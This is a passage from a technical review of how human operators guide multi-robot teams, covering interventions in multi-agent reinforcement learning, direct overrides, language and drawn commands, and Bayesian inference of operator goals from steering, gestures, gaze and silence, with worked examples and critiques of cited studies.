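| Corridor | 6 against 24 | 93.7 | 100 |

The average gain from human help is ten percentage points, and more than half of it comes from the map with five units against six. On that map, the automatic method put all five units into one group, while people split them up and kept healthy units in front of damaged ones. On the two hardest maps, MMM2 and Corridor, HARP won 93.7 per cent of its battles even without human help. Two earlier grouping methods won fewer than half of theirs on MMM2 and none on Corridor.

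HARP requested help on 2.6 per cent of steps on the easiest map and on about 20 per cent on the two maps where the team was outnumbered by one. Helping on one step in five takes a lot of attention from an operator who has other work. The results don't isolate the effect of regrouping, because the units also carried out actions that people supplied. A comparison in which people could change only the groups would show how much regrouping contributes. Hu and colleagues describe their helpers as non-experts but do not say how many took part.

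On real robots, HARP would need a reliable connection to the whole team, because its critic stays in use during the mission and takes every robot's internal state as input. Like M3HF's check on comments, the critic evaluates the operator's advice by the task reward, so it may rate a useful grouping as bad if that reward leaves out the operator's reason for suggesting it.

### Overriding individual robots

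An operator can also replace a robot's actions directly. The policy receives nothing new in this case, because the software discards its output for as long as the person is in control. For robot i, the action is

uᵢ = φᵢ u_H,i + (1 − φᵢ) u_A,i

where u_H,i is the person's action, u_A,i is the policy's action, and φᵢ is 1 when the person has control and 0 otherwise.

In an early paper on this approach, *Human and Multi-Agent collaboration in a human-MARL teaming framework*, Navidi, Lustigman and colleagues (2020) presented COGMENT, an open-source system that passes observations and actions between people, learned agents and a simulator. They report that it greatly reduced human effort in a task with drones, but give no figures. Later versions can assign several controllers to one drone in order of priority, so that a person's command overrides the policy's.

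In *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, Islam, Das and colleagues (2023) used COGMENT to simulate the defence of an airport. Five defending drones had to get within 10 metres of an intruding drone before it reached a restricted zone. Each defender observed the relative positions of the intruder and the zone over the last three time steps, but not its teammates, and chose only which way to turn. The operator had a map of the whole area and could select any defender and set waypoints for it, which the drone followed instead of its policy.

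Thirty people agreed to take part, and 11 provided demonstrations and completed the survey. Most were familiar with AI and games, but 80 per cent had no experience of drone control or defence. They first controlled all five drones themselves for 30 to 40 games, then corrected a trained team for another 30 to 40. After each round, they rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire with six scales.

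Correcting the trained team required less mental effort (p = 0.0006) and caused less frustration (p = 0.0014) than controlling every drone. Participants also reported less time pressure and less effort overall, and rated their own performance higher. Physical demand did not differ significantly. Everyone corrected the trained team second, so practice with the game may explain some of the improvement. Still, supervising five competent drones is plausibly easier than steering all five.

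The study's evidence on performance is less complete. The table shows the percentage of games won in two scenarios. In the harder one, the intruder flew through a random point on its way to the zone.

| Who controlled the defenders | Simple scenario | Harder scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People | 62 | 64 |
| A hand-written rule | about 60 | 53 |
| The trained policy | about 90 | about 80 |
| The trained policy with live corrections | not reported | not reported |

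Islam and colleagues conclude that people and AI did better together than either did alone, but their win rates come from policies that learned from corrected games and then played without a person. A new policy whose training data included 500 winning games with human corrections won more than 80 per cent of games after 1,000 training games, whereas one trained from scratch needed 5,000 or more. It also learned faster than a policy given 500 winning games that people had played entirely themselves (p = 0.0002). The corrected games may have been better training data because they covered more of the airspace than games played by people or the policy alone.

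These results support using corrections to train a team, but they do not show whether corrections helped during the games where people made them. The policy alone won more often than the people alone, so a person who overrode it could easily have made the team less likely to win. The self-rated performance scores do not resolve this question, since people may feel they performed well because a competent team did most of the work.

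A person is most likely to help when they know something that the robots don't. *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a later version of the simulation. A fixed rule assigned each defender to the nearest attacker, and a learned policy then flew the defender towards it. In one attack on five defenders, the two attackers nearest the airport were decoys and the third was the real threat. The trained team chased the decoys and lost. With an operator's help, it stopped the attack. This is a single demonstration with one human expert, so it shows that an operator can rescue the team but not how often that would happen.

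The failure came from the rule that chose each drone's target, while the learned policy was good at reaching the target it was given. An operator could therefore intervene better by giving each drone a new target and leaving the flying to the policy, which already takes the target's position as an input. The operator would make one decision per drone instead of steering continuously, but even this becomes impractical in large teams. In another simulated run, 50 defenders stopped 100 attackers, and Arabneydi and colleagues note that no human operator could have handled an attack of that size in real time.

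Overriding one robot can also leave a gap in the team. In the airport study, the defenders could not observe one another, so if the operator pulled one away from the zone, the other four had no information to make them cover for it.

### Giving the whole team a command

A command in ordinary language can redirect every robot at once, but only if the policy has learned to respond to it. Large language models can interpret such commands, but they usually need a fast connection to a server and may respond too slowly to control movement. *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (Sebastián, Pfitzer and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a large model only before the mission and transfers its output to a small network on each robot. The command is an input to a finished policy, whereas the comments in M3HF changed the rewards during training.

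The method represents a task as a finite automaton, which is a set of subtasks with rules about which events lead from one to the next. For a search mission, the automaton might start with "search the area", move to "carry the person to base" when a robot finds someone, and return to "search the area" if there is another person to find. Preparing the team takes three steps:

1. A large model writes automata for many tasks, and a program takes random walks through them to record sequences of events and subtasks.
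2. A small recurrent network, which has an internal memory, learns from these sequences to keep track of the current subtask.
3. The recurrent network is frozen, and reinforcement learning trains a second network to carry out each subtask.

During a mission, a computer converts the command into an embedding E, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sends it to the robots. Each robot then updates its memory x and chooses an action a:

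x_k = f(x_{k−1}, p_k | E)

a_k ~ g(a | o_k, x_k)

where p_k records the latest events, such as a switch turning on, and o_k contains observations from the robot and its neighbours. Neighbours can also share events. Each robot runs its own copy of both networks, so two robots can be at different stages of the same task.

The recurrent network tracked the subtasks perfectly on test sequences and ignored events that belonged to other tasks. In a simulation, three robots had to press switches in three rooms to reach their goals. A policy rewarded only for reaching the goals rarely got beyond the first switch. A policy with hand-designed rewards for each stage did better but still failed when the robots started in different rooms. The language-driven team, which used the recurrent network, completed the task reliably. It occasionally failed when the instructions were badly worded, such as one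 to go to "the second release plate in the room after the left-most bay".

A harder simulation tested whether a team could follow an order of priorities. Two scouts had to find two casualties, and two carriers had to lift each casualty together. The command either specified no order, put one casualty first, or forbade the scouts to look for the second casualty until the first was safe. The table shows the percentage of 20 runs that succeeded within 250 steps.

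| Method | Either first | Casualty 1 first | Casualty 2 first | No early search for casualty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastián and colleagues' network | 65 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Larger distilled language model | 60 | 45 | 50 | 60 |
| LATMOS, which receives no command | 55 | 35 | 50 | 40 |

The small network did about as well as a language model with 168 times as many parameters, which is useful for robots with limited computing power. But the results are weak evidence that the team followed its commands. LATMOS, a similar recurrent method that never received the command, did slightly better than the small network when the command put one casualty first. It did much worse only when the command forbade an early search, with 8 successes against 12, and that difference could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.34). With a limit of 800 steps, all three methods succeeded every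 time, including LATMOS. A better test would measure how often each team disobeyed its command.

Sebastián and colleagues also tried a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, as a live planner that chose each robot's actions every 20 steps. It never completed the rescue because it could not keep the two carriers synchronised. Much stronger models have appeared since its release in 2024, so the result is better evidence of how hard it is to control tightly coordinated movement at long intervals than of what current models can plan.

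The small network still performed well under some kinds of disruption. Its average success rate within 250 steps stayed at 50 per cent when the researchers reworded the commands, and fell to 42.5 per cent when they randomly deleted a fifth of the events. A policy trained with three robots also worked with up to 12 in simulation, although performance gradually declined.

The researchers then ran the policy on three real wheeled robots without further training. The robots had to find a flag, bring it to a switch and continue to their goals, while a motion-capture system supplied their positions. Six of the eight runs included disruptions. In some, a person moved the robots by hand, and in others the system signaled that the robots had lost the flag. In one run, the robots found the flag after about three seconds, lost it at six and turned back, found it again at nine and went on to the switch.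 The team recovered from the disruptions, although it followed its course poorly when people pushed the robots around a lot.

In all of these runs, events changed but the command stayed the same, so they do not test what happens when an operator changes their mind. Replacing E is easy, but each robot's memory x would still reflect its progress under the old command. A robot that had already found the purple flag might treat a new order to find the green one as partly complete. Resetting the memory would avoid this but would also erase useful facts, such as that the switch was already on. If the new command reached the robots at different times, some would still be working on the old task after others had started the new one. Training on sequences in which the command changes partway through would be a natural way to prepare a team for this.

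### Translating a command for a planner

A language model can also be used only to translate the operator's instructions, without any control over the robots. In OATH, the system that Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming*, the model classifies each instruction as a new task, a new obstacle or a change of priority, then fills in a short structured record. If the operator reports a special task at coordinates (5, 19.5) for delivery to point C, the record contains the type of instruction, the pickup position and the destination.

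A conventional planner then groups nearby tasks, using travel distances that take walls into account, and the robots bid for the groups according to their distance and abilities. An optimiser chooses and orders each robot's tasks. When a new task arrives, the planner adds a point to its existing map and includes the task in the next round of bidding, while busy robots carry on. In simulation, the whole update took about five seconds. Li and colleagues also ran the system on real TurtleBot robots.

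The planner's constraints stop it from giving a robot a task that the robot cannot do or more items than it can carry, whatever the language model writes. A learned policy does not guarantee this. But the planner can act only on the three types of instruction that its designers anticipated, and it needs an explicit map and a list of tasks. It would be of little help with tasks such as lifting a casualty together, where the difficulty is in the movements.

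The main risk is that the language model misinterprets the operator. If an instruction is ambiguous or missing a detail, OATH prompts the operator to clarify it. For example, if the operator gave only an item's position, OATH might prompt for the delivery location. This doesn't catch a record that is complete but wrong, such as one that lists room D when the operator said room B. Because the record is short and readable, a system could show it to the operator for confirmation before acting. This would add a delay, so it makes most sense for commands that are hard to reverse.

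An operator cannot check an embedding in the same way, since it is only a list of numbers. But Sebastián and colleagues' method includes a small decoder, used in training, that converts a robot's memory into the name of a subtask. Displaying that name for each robot could let an operator notice when one starts the wrong subtask.

### Drawing where the robots should go

Some commands are easier to draw than to describe. Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems*, let an operator shade a map on a touchscreen, with blue for areas to explore and green for areas to avoid. The system turns the drawing into a target distribution, which is the share of its time the swarm should spend in each part of the map. The robots follow this distribution using a mathematical controller and need no learned policy.

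The controller compares the drawing with where the robots have been. It breaks both into simple wave patterns (a Fourier series) and reduces the ergodic metric

Σ_k Λ_k (c_k − φ_k)²

where φ_k is the strength of pattern k in the drawing, c_k is its strength in the swarm's movements so far, and Λ_k is a fixed weight. If an area has received less time than the drawing calls for, the robots gain by going there. They share their c_k values, so each can take account of where the others have been, but each calculates its own movements. A robot that loses contact continues to follow the drawing alone.

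The operator therefore draws the same thing for any number of robots. In simulation, swarms of 10, 25 and 50 ground robots all matched the same drawing after about 1,200 seconds. In another test, 50 robots gathered in the centre of the map, then scattered after the operator marked the centre as an area to avoid. The operator changed the command during the run, which the language-driven team did not face. Meyer and colleagues also tested the system outdoors with a smaller team, as part of a US military research programme on swarms. In that work, operators used a touch surface that changes friction under the finger, so they could feel where buildings were without looking down.

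A drawing can still have an effect the operator did not intend. If the operator marks only areas to explore, those areas get a value of 1 and the rest of the map gets a value close to 0. If the operator also marks an area to avoid, that area gets 0 and all unmarked areas get 0.5. On a map of 100 equal squares, ten squares marked for exploration should receive more than 99 per cent of the swarm's time if nothing else is marked. If the operator then marks ten other squares to avoid, the total value becomes 10 × 1 + 80 × 0.5 = 50, and the share of the squares marked for exploration falls to 20 per cent. An operator who only wanted to warn the robots about one dangerous street would have sent most of them away from the area that mattered. Displaying the percentages before deployment would let the operator see this.

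Another limitation is that green shading lowers the time robots should spend in an area but does not forbid them to enter. A drawing can also specify only places and their relative importance, so the operator cannot use one to tell two carriers to lift a casualty together. To have the team search area C only after it has finished area A, the operator must wait and draw again.

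## Inferring the operator's goal from partial signals

An operator who is too busy to type a command or draw on a map still gives signals the robots can observe, such as steering one of them, pointing, or opening one camera picture rather than another. Each signal fits some goals better than others. Bayesian goal inference combines the signals into a goal belief, the probability the robots assign to each goal the operator might have.

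### Updating a goal belief

The method starts from a list of possible goals and a prior, which is the belief before any signal arrives. It also needs a model of the operator that gives the probability of each signal under each goal. After a signal, Bayes' rule updates the belief in every goal g:

P(g | signal) = P(signal | g) P(g) / Σ P(signal | g′) P(g′)

The numerator multiplies the old belief in a goal by how likely the signal is if the operator has that goal. The denominator adds up this product over all the goals g′, so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

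Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025) use a simple model of the operator in *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*. Its rationality parameter q runs from 0, for an operator who acts at random, to 1, for one who always takes the best action for their goal. With n possible actions, the operator takes the best one with probability q + (1 − q)/n and each of the others with probability (1 − q)/n.

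Suppose the search operator steers robot 1 with four moves (up, down, left and right), and q is 0.6. The best move for the operator's goal then has probability 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7, and each other move has probability 0.1. At first, "up" is the best move for A and C, but not for B, because the routes to A and C start the same way. The operator steers up twice and then left, and that left move is the best one only for A.

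| Signal | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Up | 0.467 | 0.067 | 0.467 |
| Up | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.495 |
| Left | 0.873 | 0.003 | 0.125 |

For the last row, the robots multiply 0.495 by 0.7 for A, 0.010 by 0.1 for B and 0.495 by 0.1 for C, then divide each result by the total, 0.397.

Another 20 upward moves along the shared stretch would still leave A and C equally likely. The turn to the left is seven times as likely under A as under C, so that one move resolves most of the uncertainty. How much it resolves depends on q: the same three moves would bring the belief in A to 0.97 if q were 0.9, but only to 0.62 if q were 0.2, so a wrong value makes the robots too sure or too hesitant. The belief also depends on the prior. If the mission briefing had given C a prior probability of 0.6 and the other areas 0.2 each, the three moves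 would leave A at 0.70.

### When the robots see only where someone went

Robots 2 and 3 may be able to see where robot 1 goes without receiving the operator's joystick commands. The two can differ, since a robot told to go straight on may skid sideways. Lin and colleagues handle this by adding up the probabilities of all the actions that could have produced the observed movement:

p_{k+1}(j) ∝ p_k(j) Σ_a P(s_{k+1} | s_k, a) π(a | s_k, j)

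p_k(j) is the belief in goal j at step k, s_k is the observed position, and a is the unseen action. P is the probability that the action leads to the next position, and π is the probability that a person with goal j would choose it. The symbol ∝ means the results still need rescaling to sum to 1. The belief summarises the earlier evidence, so the robots need to store only the belief and the latest position.

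In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, a move usually goes in the intended direction with probability 0.95 and slips to each side with probability 0.025. If the goal is A, the chance that robot 1 moves left at the fork is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.67. If the goal is C, for which the best move is still up, the chance is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.025 + 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.115. The observed turn therefore favours A over C by a factor of 5.8 instead of 7. Over the whole sequence, the belief in A reaches about 0.85 instead of 0.87, so losing access to the commands makes little difference when movement is this reliable.

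The evidence for one goal says little about the next, so the method starts afresh when the person completes a task. It simulates many continuations from the person's current position and counts how often each remaining task comes next. A second rationality parameter, α, then blends these shares with an even split:

p(j) = α × (share of simulations that reach j next) + (1 − α) / (number of tasks left)

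If robot 1 has finished A, and 80 per cent of the simulations go to C next and 20 per cent to B, an α of 0.5 gives C a probability of 0.65 and B a probability of 0.35. The parameters q and α describe different failings. Someone with a high q and a low α drives efficiently to each place but visits the places in a haphazard order.

Lin and colleagues tested this with one simulated person and one software agent on a grid of 64 cells with nine tasks. As the person moved, the average probability that the agent assigned to the person's true goal rose from 1/9 towards 1. The simulated person followed the same kind of model that the agent used for its inference, so this result is close to a best case. The rest of their work is on training the agent to act on its belief.

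Two of the method's assumptions need care in a team. The first is that the operator's intended task does not change. If an operator abandons task A halfway, the evidence from their later actions must outweigh all the earlier evidence for A before the method favours another task. The second is that nobody else will help, which affects the actions the model calculates as best for the operator. A search operator who expects robot 2 to cover area B has no reason to steer robot 1 there, so in that case robot 1 not moving towards B is not evidence that the operator doesn't want B searched.

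### Steering a real interface

People's steering is less regular than the model's. Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition*, worked with four expert operators, who each drove a simulated ground robot around four maps, five times per map. The method doesn't estimate how good each steering command is. For every goal on the list, it measures the length l of the drivable path to the goal and the angle φ between the robot's heading and the goal, rescales both to run from 0 to 1, and uses

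P(signal | g) ∝ exp(−φ/0.6) × exp(−l/0.4)

At the far end of the scale, angle reduces a goal's likelihood to 19 per cent of its full value and path length reduces it to 8 per cent, so path length affects the estimate more. The robot uses position as evidence at every step, so it could assign an increasing probability to a goal just because the operator had stopped beside it.

A switching term allows for the operator changing their mind. Before each update, every goal keeps 80 per cent of its probability, and the other 20 per cent is split equally among the other goals. Applied to the final row of the search example, this would turn 0.873, 0.003 and 0.125 into 0.711, 0.102 and 0.187. The robots lose some of what they have learned, but a goal they had almost ruled out can recover quickly. If no informative signals followed, each goal's probability would drift back to one third.

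Operators could also click their goal on the map. A click set that goal's probability to 0.95, which then declined steadily to 0.35 over ten seconds. A click is therefore strong but temporary evidence, whereas the commands in the previous section stayed in force until the operator replaced them.

In *A Supervised Machine Learning Approach to Operator Intent Recognition*, Tsagkournis, Panagopoulos and colleagues (2023) replaced the formula with a random forest, a set of 50 decision trees that vote on the goal. They trained it on labelled drives in two other simulated environments, using the robot's approach velocity and its straight-line distance and angle to each goal. They then replayed the 2021 recordings, so both methods were tested on the same human driving. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions over the whole of each drive.

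| Task | Bayesian method | Learned classifier | Bayesian method with clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change goal halfway on a simple map | 85.3 | 95.6 | not tested |
| Reach one goal behind obstacles | 94.0 | 88.9 | not tested |
| Visit three goals in order | 67.7 | 67.7 | 91.5 |
| Visit two of five goals, picked at random | 65.0 | 44.9 | 95.6 |

Neither method is better overall. The classifier did best on the simplest map and worst on the map with the most goals, probably because it was trained on few layouts and classifies each moment without using its earlier estimates. Measuring distance by path length helped the Bayesian method when obstacles were in the way. In those cases, an earlier Bayesian method that used straight-line distance was right only 17.9 per cent of the time.

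In the third row, which is the most informative, the robot started out facing goal b, but the operator meant to visit a first. The paths to both were about equally long, so the heading pointed to the wrong goal. Two different algorithms failed there at the same rate, which suggests that the information was missing from the signals. This is the same problem as with A and C on the shared road, and only a different kind of signal, such as a click, could solve it. The improvement from clicking therefore reflects the addition of one easy, explicit hint more than better inference. All of these figures come from four experts and one simulated robot.

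### Predicting a direction without a list of goals

Both methods need to know every possible goal in advance. A search operator may instead turn aside because the camera shows something nobody had marked on the map. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction*, therefore predict a region of likely movement. The region is a flat cone that starts at the robot and points in the average direction of its recent movement under human control:

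0 ≤ x ≤ h and |y| ≤ (r/h) x

where x is the distance ahead, y is the distance to the side, h is how far ahead the prediction reaches, and r is half the cone's width at the far end. With h = 4 metres and r = 2 metres, the cone is one metre wide a metre ahead and four metres wide at its far end, so it allows for more uncertainty further into the future.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning decides every half second whether to change the robot's planned path and, if so, how long and wide to make the cone. The planner then routes the robot through the obstacle-free point on the cone's far edge that is nearest to the final destination. Training used artificial drives that wound between obstacles in many different ways, with no human data.

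On 256 such drives, the predicted path was on average 0.88 metres from the path the simulated person wanted, compared with 1.32 metres for a planner that kept recalculating the shortest route to the final destination. The learned policy changed the path at only 20 per cent of its decisions. It rarely did so near junctions, where the person might go several ways, and more often along the passages between them, where obstacles left fewer options. In the search mission, such a policy would wait until robot 1 was past the fork before committing to a new route.

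In a study with ten people and a real robot, participants spent 60.4 per cent less time at the controls with this method than with direct driving, and they reported less workload. These results measure how useful the assistance was, not how often the robot understood what a person wanted, and a cone has no goal label to check. A direction is also less useful to a team than a destination, because robot 2 cannot tell from a cone covering the next four metres of robot 1's journey that it should go ahead to area A.

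### Gestures and gaze

A gesture is usually deliberate, but the robots still have to identify it. *Gesture based Human-Swarm Interactions for Formation Control using interpreters* (Suresh and Martínez, 2018) uses an armband with eight sensors that measure the electrical activity of the forearm muscles. Five times a second, software calculates the average and spread of each sensor's signal over the past second, which gives 16 numbers. A hidden Markov model then estimates which of five gestures the person is making. This model works like the goal belief with a switching term, except that the hidden quantity is the gesture. The training data come from one minute of practice, with 12 seconds for each gesture.

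A separate filter tracks the arm's movement, so the person can draw a shape in the air and use the gestures as mouse clicks. A central program converts the drawing into positions for 50 simulated robots. Suresh had earlier tested similar gestures and found an average accuracy of over 90 per cent. Suresh and Martínez saw similar results in preliminary trials but did not formally measure accuracy again.

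They did measure drawing, by having a user trace a pentagon in one-minute trials, five with the armband and five with a mouse. The armband's average error was about a third larger (0.040 against 0.030), although they describe the errors as about the same. The user also drew more slowly with the armband, completing 5.8 loops per minute against 8.2 with the mouse. The last armband trial was nearly as accurate as the best mouse trial, so practice may close some of the gap.

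Recognising a gesture is only the first step in inferring a goal. If the operator gestured "left", and the decoder was right 90 per cent of the time with its errors spread evenly over the other three moves, the signal would favour A over C by a factor of 5.3 instead of 7. The belief in A would rise from 0.495 to 0.84 instead of 0.87. The update still works with this much noise if the robots know how often the decoder is wrong.

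Several weak signals together can predict a person's goal much better than any one of them. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on connected robots, describes a system that combined head direction, hand direction and hand movement to predict which object a person would reach for. It was 85 per cent more accurate than the best single cue, and a real robot arm used the predictions to keep out of the person's way. This evidence concerns objects within arm's reach. A remote operator looks at a screen, so their gaze shows which robot or map area has their attention, but not necessarily what they want, because people also look at places they have just decided against.

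Gaze has been better tested as a way to estimate how well the operator knows what is going on. The survey describes *Estimating Situation Awareness for Human-Robot Teaming* (Ali, Robert and Tilbury, 2025), which used eye tracking and task behaviour to classify an operator's situation awareness as high or low, with 74 per cent accuracy in a simulated task with two robots. This is one of the few results here that involve more than one robot, but it concerns the operator's awareness rather than their goal. It is indirectly useful for inferring the goal because it helps with the most common signal.

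### Interpreting silence

An operator supervising several robots gives each one no input most of the time. If robots 2 and 3 set off for location A and the operator doesn't object, the operator may approve, may be watching robot 1, or may have noticed that A is the wrong destination but decided that something else is more urgent.

Many systems are designed to treat a lack of input as approval. In Zhang and colleagues' shared control system, for example, a robot that receives no input keeps to its planned path. This is reasonable when one person watches one robot. In the simulated trials, operators took extra time to look over the new path before letting go of the controls, so they let go deliberately. But when an operator hasn't looked at the new path, a lack of input doesn't indicate approval.

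Bayes' rule can treat silence as a signal if the model of the operator includes attention. Suppose A and C are equally likely, and the team is heading for A. Within ten seconds, an attentive operator who wanted C would correct the robots 80 per cent of the time. An operator who wanted A would leave them alone, and an inattentive one would do nothing in either case. If w is the probability that the operator is paying attention, then

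P(silence | A) = 1 and P(silence | C) = 1 − 0.8w

With w = 1, ten seconds of silence raises the belief in A from 0.5 to 0.83. Suppose instead that the robots estimate w with a classifier that is right 74 per cent of the time, that its errors are equally common in both directions, and that operators are attentive half the time. If the classifier reports high awareness, w is 0.74 and the belief in A rises to 0.71. If it reports low awareness, w is 0.26 and the belief rises only to 0.56. Even a mediocre estimate of attention therefore noticeably changes how much the robots can infer from silence. The difference would be smaller in practice, because an operator can understand the overall mission well without watching robot 3.

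Long silences are especially easy to misread, because an operator who is distracted now will probably still be distracted ten seconds later. In the low-awareness case, a robot that treated a 50-second silence as five independent ten-second silences would raise its belief in A to 0.76. If the operator's attention doesn't change over the whole period, the correct belief is 0.57, hardly more than after the first ten seconds. Waiting longer would not help, because an inattentive operator is equally likely to stay silent under both goals.

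Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Wong and Seet, who found that supervising more robots can reduce situation awareness and that more automation may encourage complacency. As teams grow, the operator's silence therefore becomes more common and less informative. A correction remains good evidence, because the operator must have noticed something to make it.

### Inferring priorities instead of places

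Two operators can both want area A searched, while one wants it done quickly and the other wants no robot damaged. In *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, Schneider (2020) reviewed 21 systems and found that nearly all estimated what a person was trying to do, but few estimated how the person wanted it done. Schneider proposes Operationalized Intent, which represents the "how" as a ranking of quality goals that the software may trade off against one another, and a list of execution constraints. Each constraint is normal, enforced (currently limiting what the software does) or overridden by the operator.

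Quality goals correspond to priorities, and constraints correspond to limits. Schneider considers "operate safely" too vague to be either, and splits it into a constraint never to exceed critical thresholds and a quality goal to avoid operating outside the normal range. A robot could then run close to a threshold when speed ranked above staying in the normal range, but it could not cross the threshold. Some constraints are soft. For example, an aircraft must normally stay above a minimum safe altitude, but the operator has to override that rule to land.

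To test whether software could estimate the ranking, Schneider recorded 21 trials in which operators flew a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. Events such as a generator failure or a new airspace restriction interrupted the missions, and the operators repeatedly ranked nine quality goals. Nine goals have 362,880 possible orders, far too many to keep a probability for each, and the data contained only 131 rankings. Schneider therefore trained a random forest on 16 of the trials to predict the order from 113 features, including the weather, the aircraft's state and the operator's control inputs, and tested it on the other five.

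Schneider measured the divergence between the predicted and actual rankings, where 0 means they are identical. The median was between 0.40 and 0.45 for all five versions of the estimator, so the predictions were far from exact. A more useful comparison is with how much operators' rankings diverged from one another in the same situation. In the best version, 41 per cent of predictions were closer to the operator's ranking than the middle half of those divergences, 43 per cent fell within that range, and 16 per cent were further away. If the estimator had been only as good a guide as another operator's ranking, the shares would have been about 25, 50 and 25 per cent.

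That version's inputs included the operator's identity and the operator's own report of which goal ranked first. The three best versions also used the fuel level and the time left before fuel ran low. Since trials of the same type followed the same script, these inputs may have helped partly by indicating how far the script had progressed. Schneider split the data by trial, so the same people could appear in both training and testing. Performance with an unfamiliar operator is therefore unknown.

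The estimator missed a change of priorities when the operator lost the radio link to the aircraft, because none of the features recorded the link's state. It also missed a change after a generator failed, even though the features recorded the failure. Its largest errors were for two operators who consistently ranked the goals differently from their colleagues. An estimator trained on a group learns what people usually want in a situation, so it is least helpful with an operator who wants something unusual.

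How strongly an action supports a particular goal also depends on the operator's priorities, and vice versa. In the search example, "left" was the best move only for A. But suppose rubble blocks the direct road to C. An operator who puts the robots' safety first would then also turn left to go round it. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the operator has this priority, the probability of "left" under C rises from 0.1 to 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28. The belief in A after the turn is then 0.71, so robots that ignored priorities would be too confident in A, at 0.87.

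### Recording what an operator perceives and decides

Testing such joint inferences requires data on what the operator perceives and chooses, as well as how they steer. Prem Maben and colleagues built their search-and-rescue platform to collect this data. It logs which camera picture the operator opens, which sensors they switch on, which routes and levels of automation they choose, and every movement command, all synchronized with the robots' data. The current version has one simulated drone and one simulated ground vehicle, but it uses the same message format as many real robots, so the software could later control hardware.

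The platform sorts these events into perceptions, decisions and actions, and places them on six levels. The top two levels cover why the operator is acting, the middle two cover what they are trying to do and with which trade-offs, and the bottom two cover how they carry it out. Schneider uses different labels and counts trade-offs as part of "how".

In an example mission, the operator of a ground vehicle spots a survivor on the video feed, marks the position and approaches slowly while using a heat sensor to check for others. The path looks clear, so the operator speeds up. Debris then blocks the way. The operator backs away, leaves the drone idle to save time, inspects the debris by camera, judges it dangerous and steers around it slowly. The goal stays the same throughout, but the priority changes from thoroughness to speed and then to stability. This change has to be inferred from the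 logs. They record that the drone stayed idle, for instance, but saving time is only one possible reason.

Prem Maben and colleagues report no accuracy for inferred intent. They plan to add Bayesian inference that updates the probabilities of possible operator intents from logged interactions. For now, the platform is a way to gather evidence, and checking the accuracy of any inference will also require independent reports of what operators wanted.

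### When each robot sees different signals

So far, the whole team has shared one belief, but robots that see different things would each hold their own. Suppose robot 2 sees all three of robot 1's moves, but robot 3 loses sight of robot 1 after the second. Robot 2 assigns A a probability of 0.873, while robot 3 still assigns A and C 0.495 each. Both have reasoned correctly from what they saw, but they may now go to different areas.

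Sharing what they know would fix this, but the robots have to combine it correctly. If they share the prior, and their signals are independent once the goal is given, the combined belief is

P(g | all signals) ∝ P(g) × L₁(g) × L₂(g) × …

where Lᵢ(g) is the probability of robot i's signals if the goal is g. Averaging the robots' beliefs is not equivalent. Starting with A and C level and B ruled out, if robot 2 has a signal that favours A by 7 to 1 and robot 3 has a different one that favours C by 3 to 1, the combined odds are 7 to 3, a belief of 0.70 in A. The average of their separate beliefs is only 0.56.

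Multiplying overstates the evidence when two robots have seen the same event. If robots 2 and 3 both watched robot 1 turn left and each counted the other's report as separate evidence, odds of 7 to 1 would become 49 to 1. The belief in A would be 0.98 when the evidence supports only 0.88. In a larger team that passes beliefs around repeatedly, a single ambiguous movement could make the robots nearly certain. The robots can avoid this by sharing the signals themselves, each with a time and an identifier, so that every robot counts each event once.

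Schneider proposes a single "intent agent", a program that observes the operator and the situation and sends one estimate of the operator's goal to all the other agents. This would make the team's behaviour consistent and give the operator one place to check and correct the estimate. However, the design depends on communication. A robot that loses contact keeps the last estimate it received, which becomes less reliable as it ages, and the intent agent stops receiving data that only that robot could collect.

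Few robot systems have tackled the problem. Nguyen and colleagues describe how Nicolescu and co-workers had two robots infer a person's current task from hand movements and exchange messages about its status to avoid duplicating work. Spoken dialogue resolved conflicts between the person and the robots, but the system had no way to reconcile two robots' conflicting estimates of the person's intent. The survey recommends labeling every shared estimate with its source, scope, uncertainty and period of validity. Robots also have to share progress, because a robot that doesn't know the team has finished searching A will keep treating movements toward A as signs that the operator wants it searched.

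Better communication cannot remove a further ambiguity. When the operator steers robot 1 towards A, they may want the whole team there, or they may be sending robot 1 to A because the others can cover B and C. If each of three robots can have any of three areas as its target, there are 27 possible assignments instead of 3 shared goals. If the prior treats all 27 as equally likely, steering robot 1 gives no information about where robots 2 and 3 should go, and each area keeps a probability of one third for each of them. If the prior allows only the three assignments that keep the team together, the same steering is equally informative about all three robots' targets. How much one robot's signals reveal about its teammates' targets therefore depends on what the designers assume about how operators divide up work.

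## Choosing the team's actions while the goal is uncertain

Once the robots have a belief about the operator's goal, they need a rule for acting on it. They can act as if the most likely goal were certain, or judge each action by how well it serves all the possible goals. They can also follow a policy trained to act on beliefs, or gather more information before committing. The best choice depends on how certain the belief is, how serious a mistake would be, and how hard it is to get more information.

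### Committing, splitting up or asking

Suppose the search team earns 10 points if all three robots go to the area the operator wants searched, 8 if two of them do, 5 if one does, and nothing otherwise. The robots can also ask the operator, who always answers correctly, but the interruption loses the team 1 point. To find the expected value of a plan, the robots multiply its score under each goal by that goal's probability and add up the results. The table shows the expected values for two of the earlier beliefs, from just before and just after the operator turned robot 1 left.

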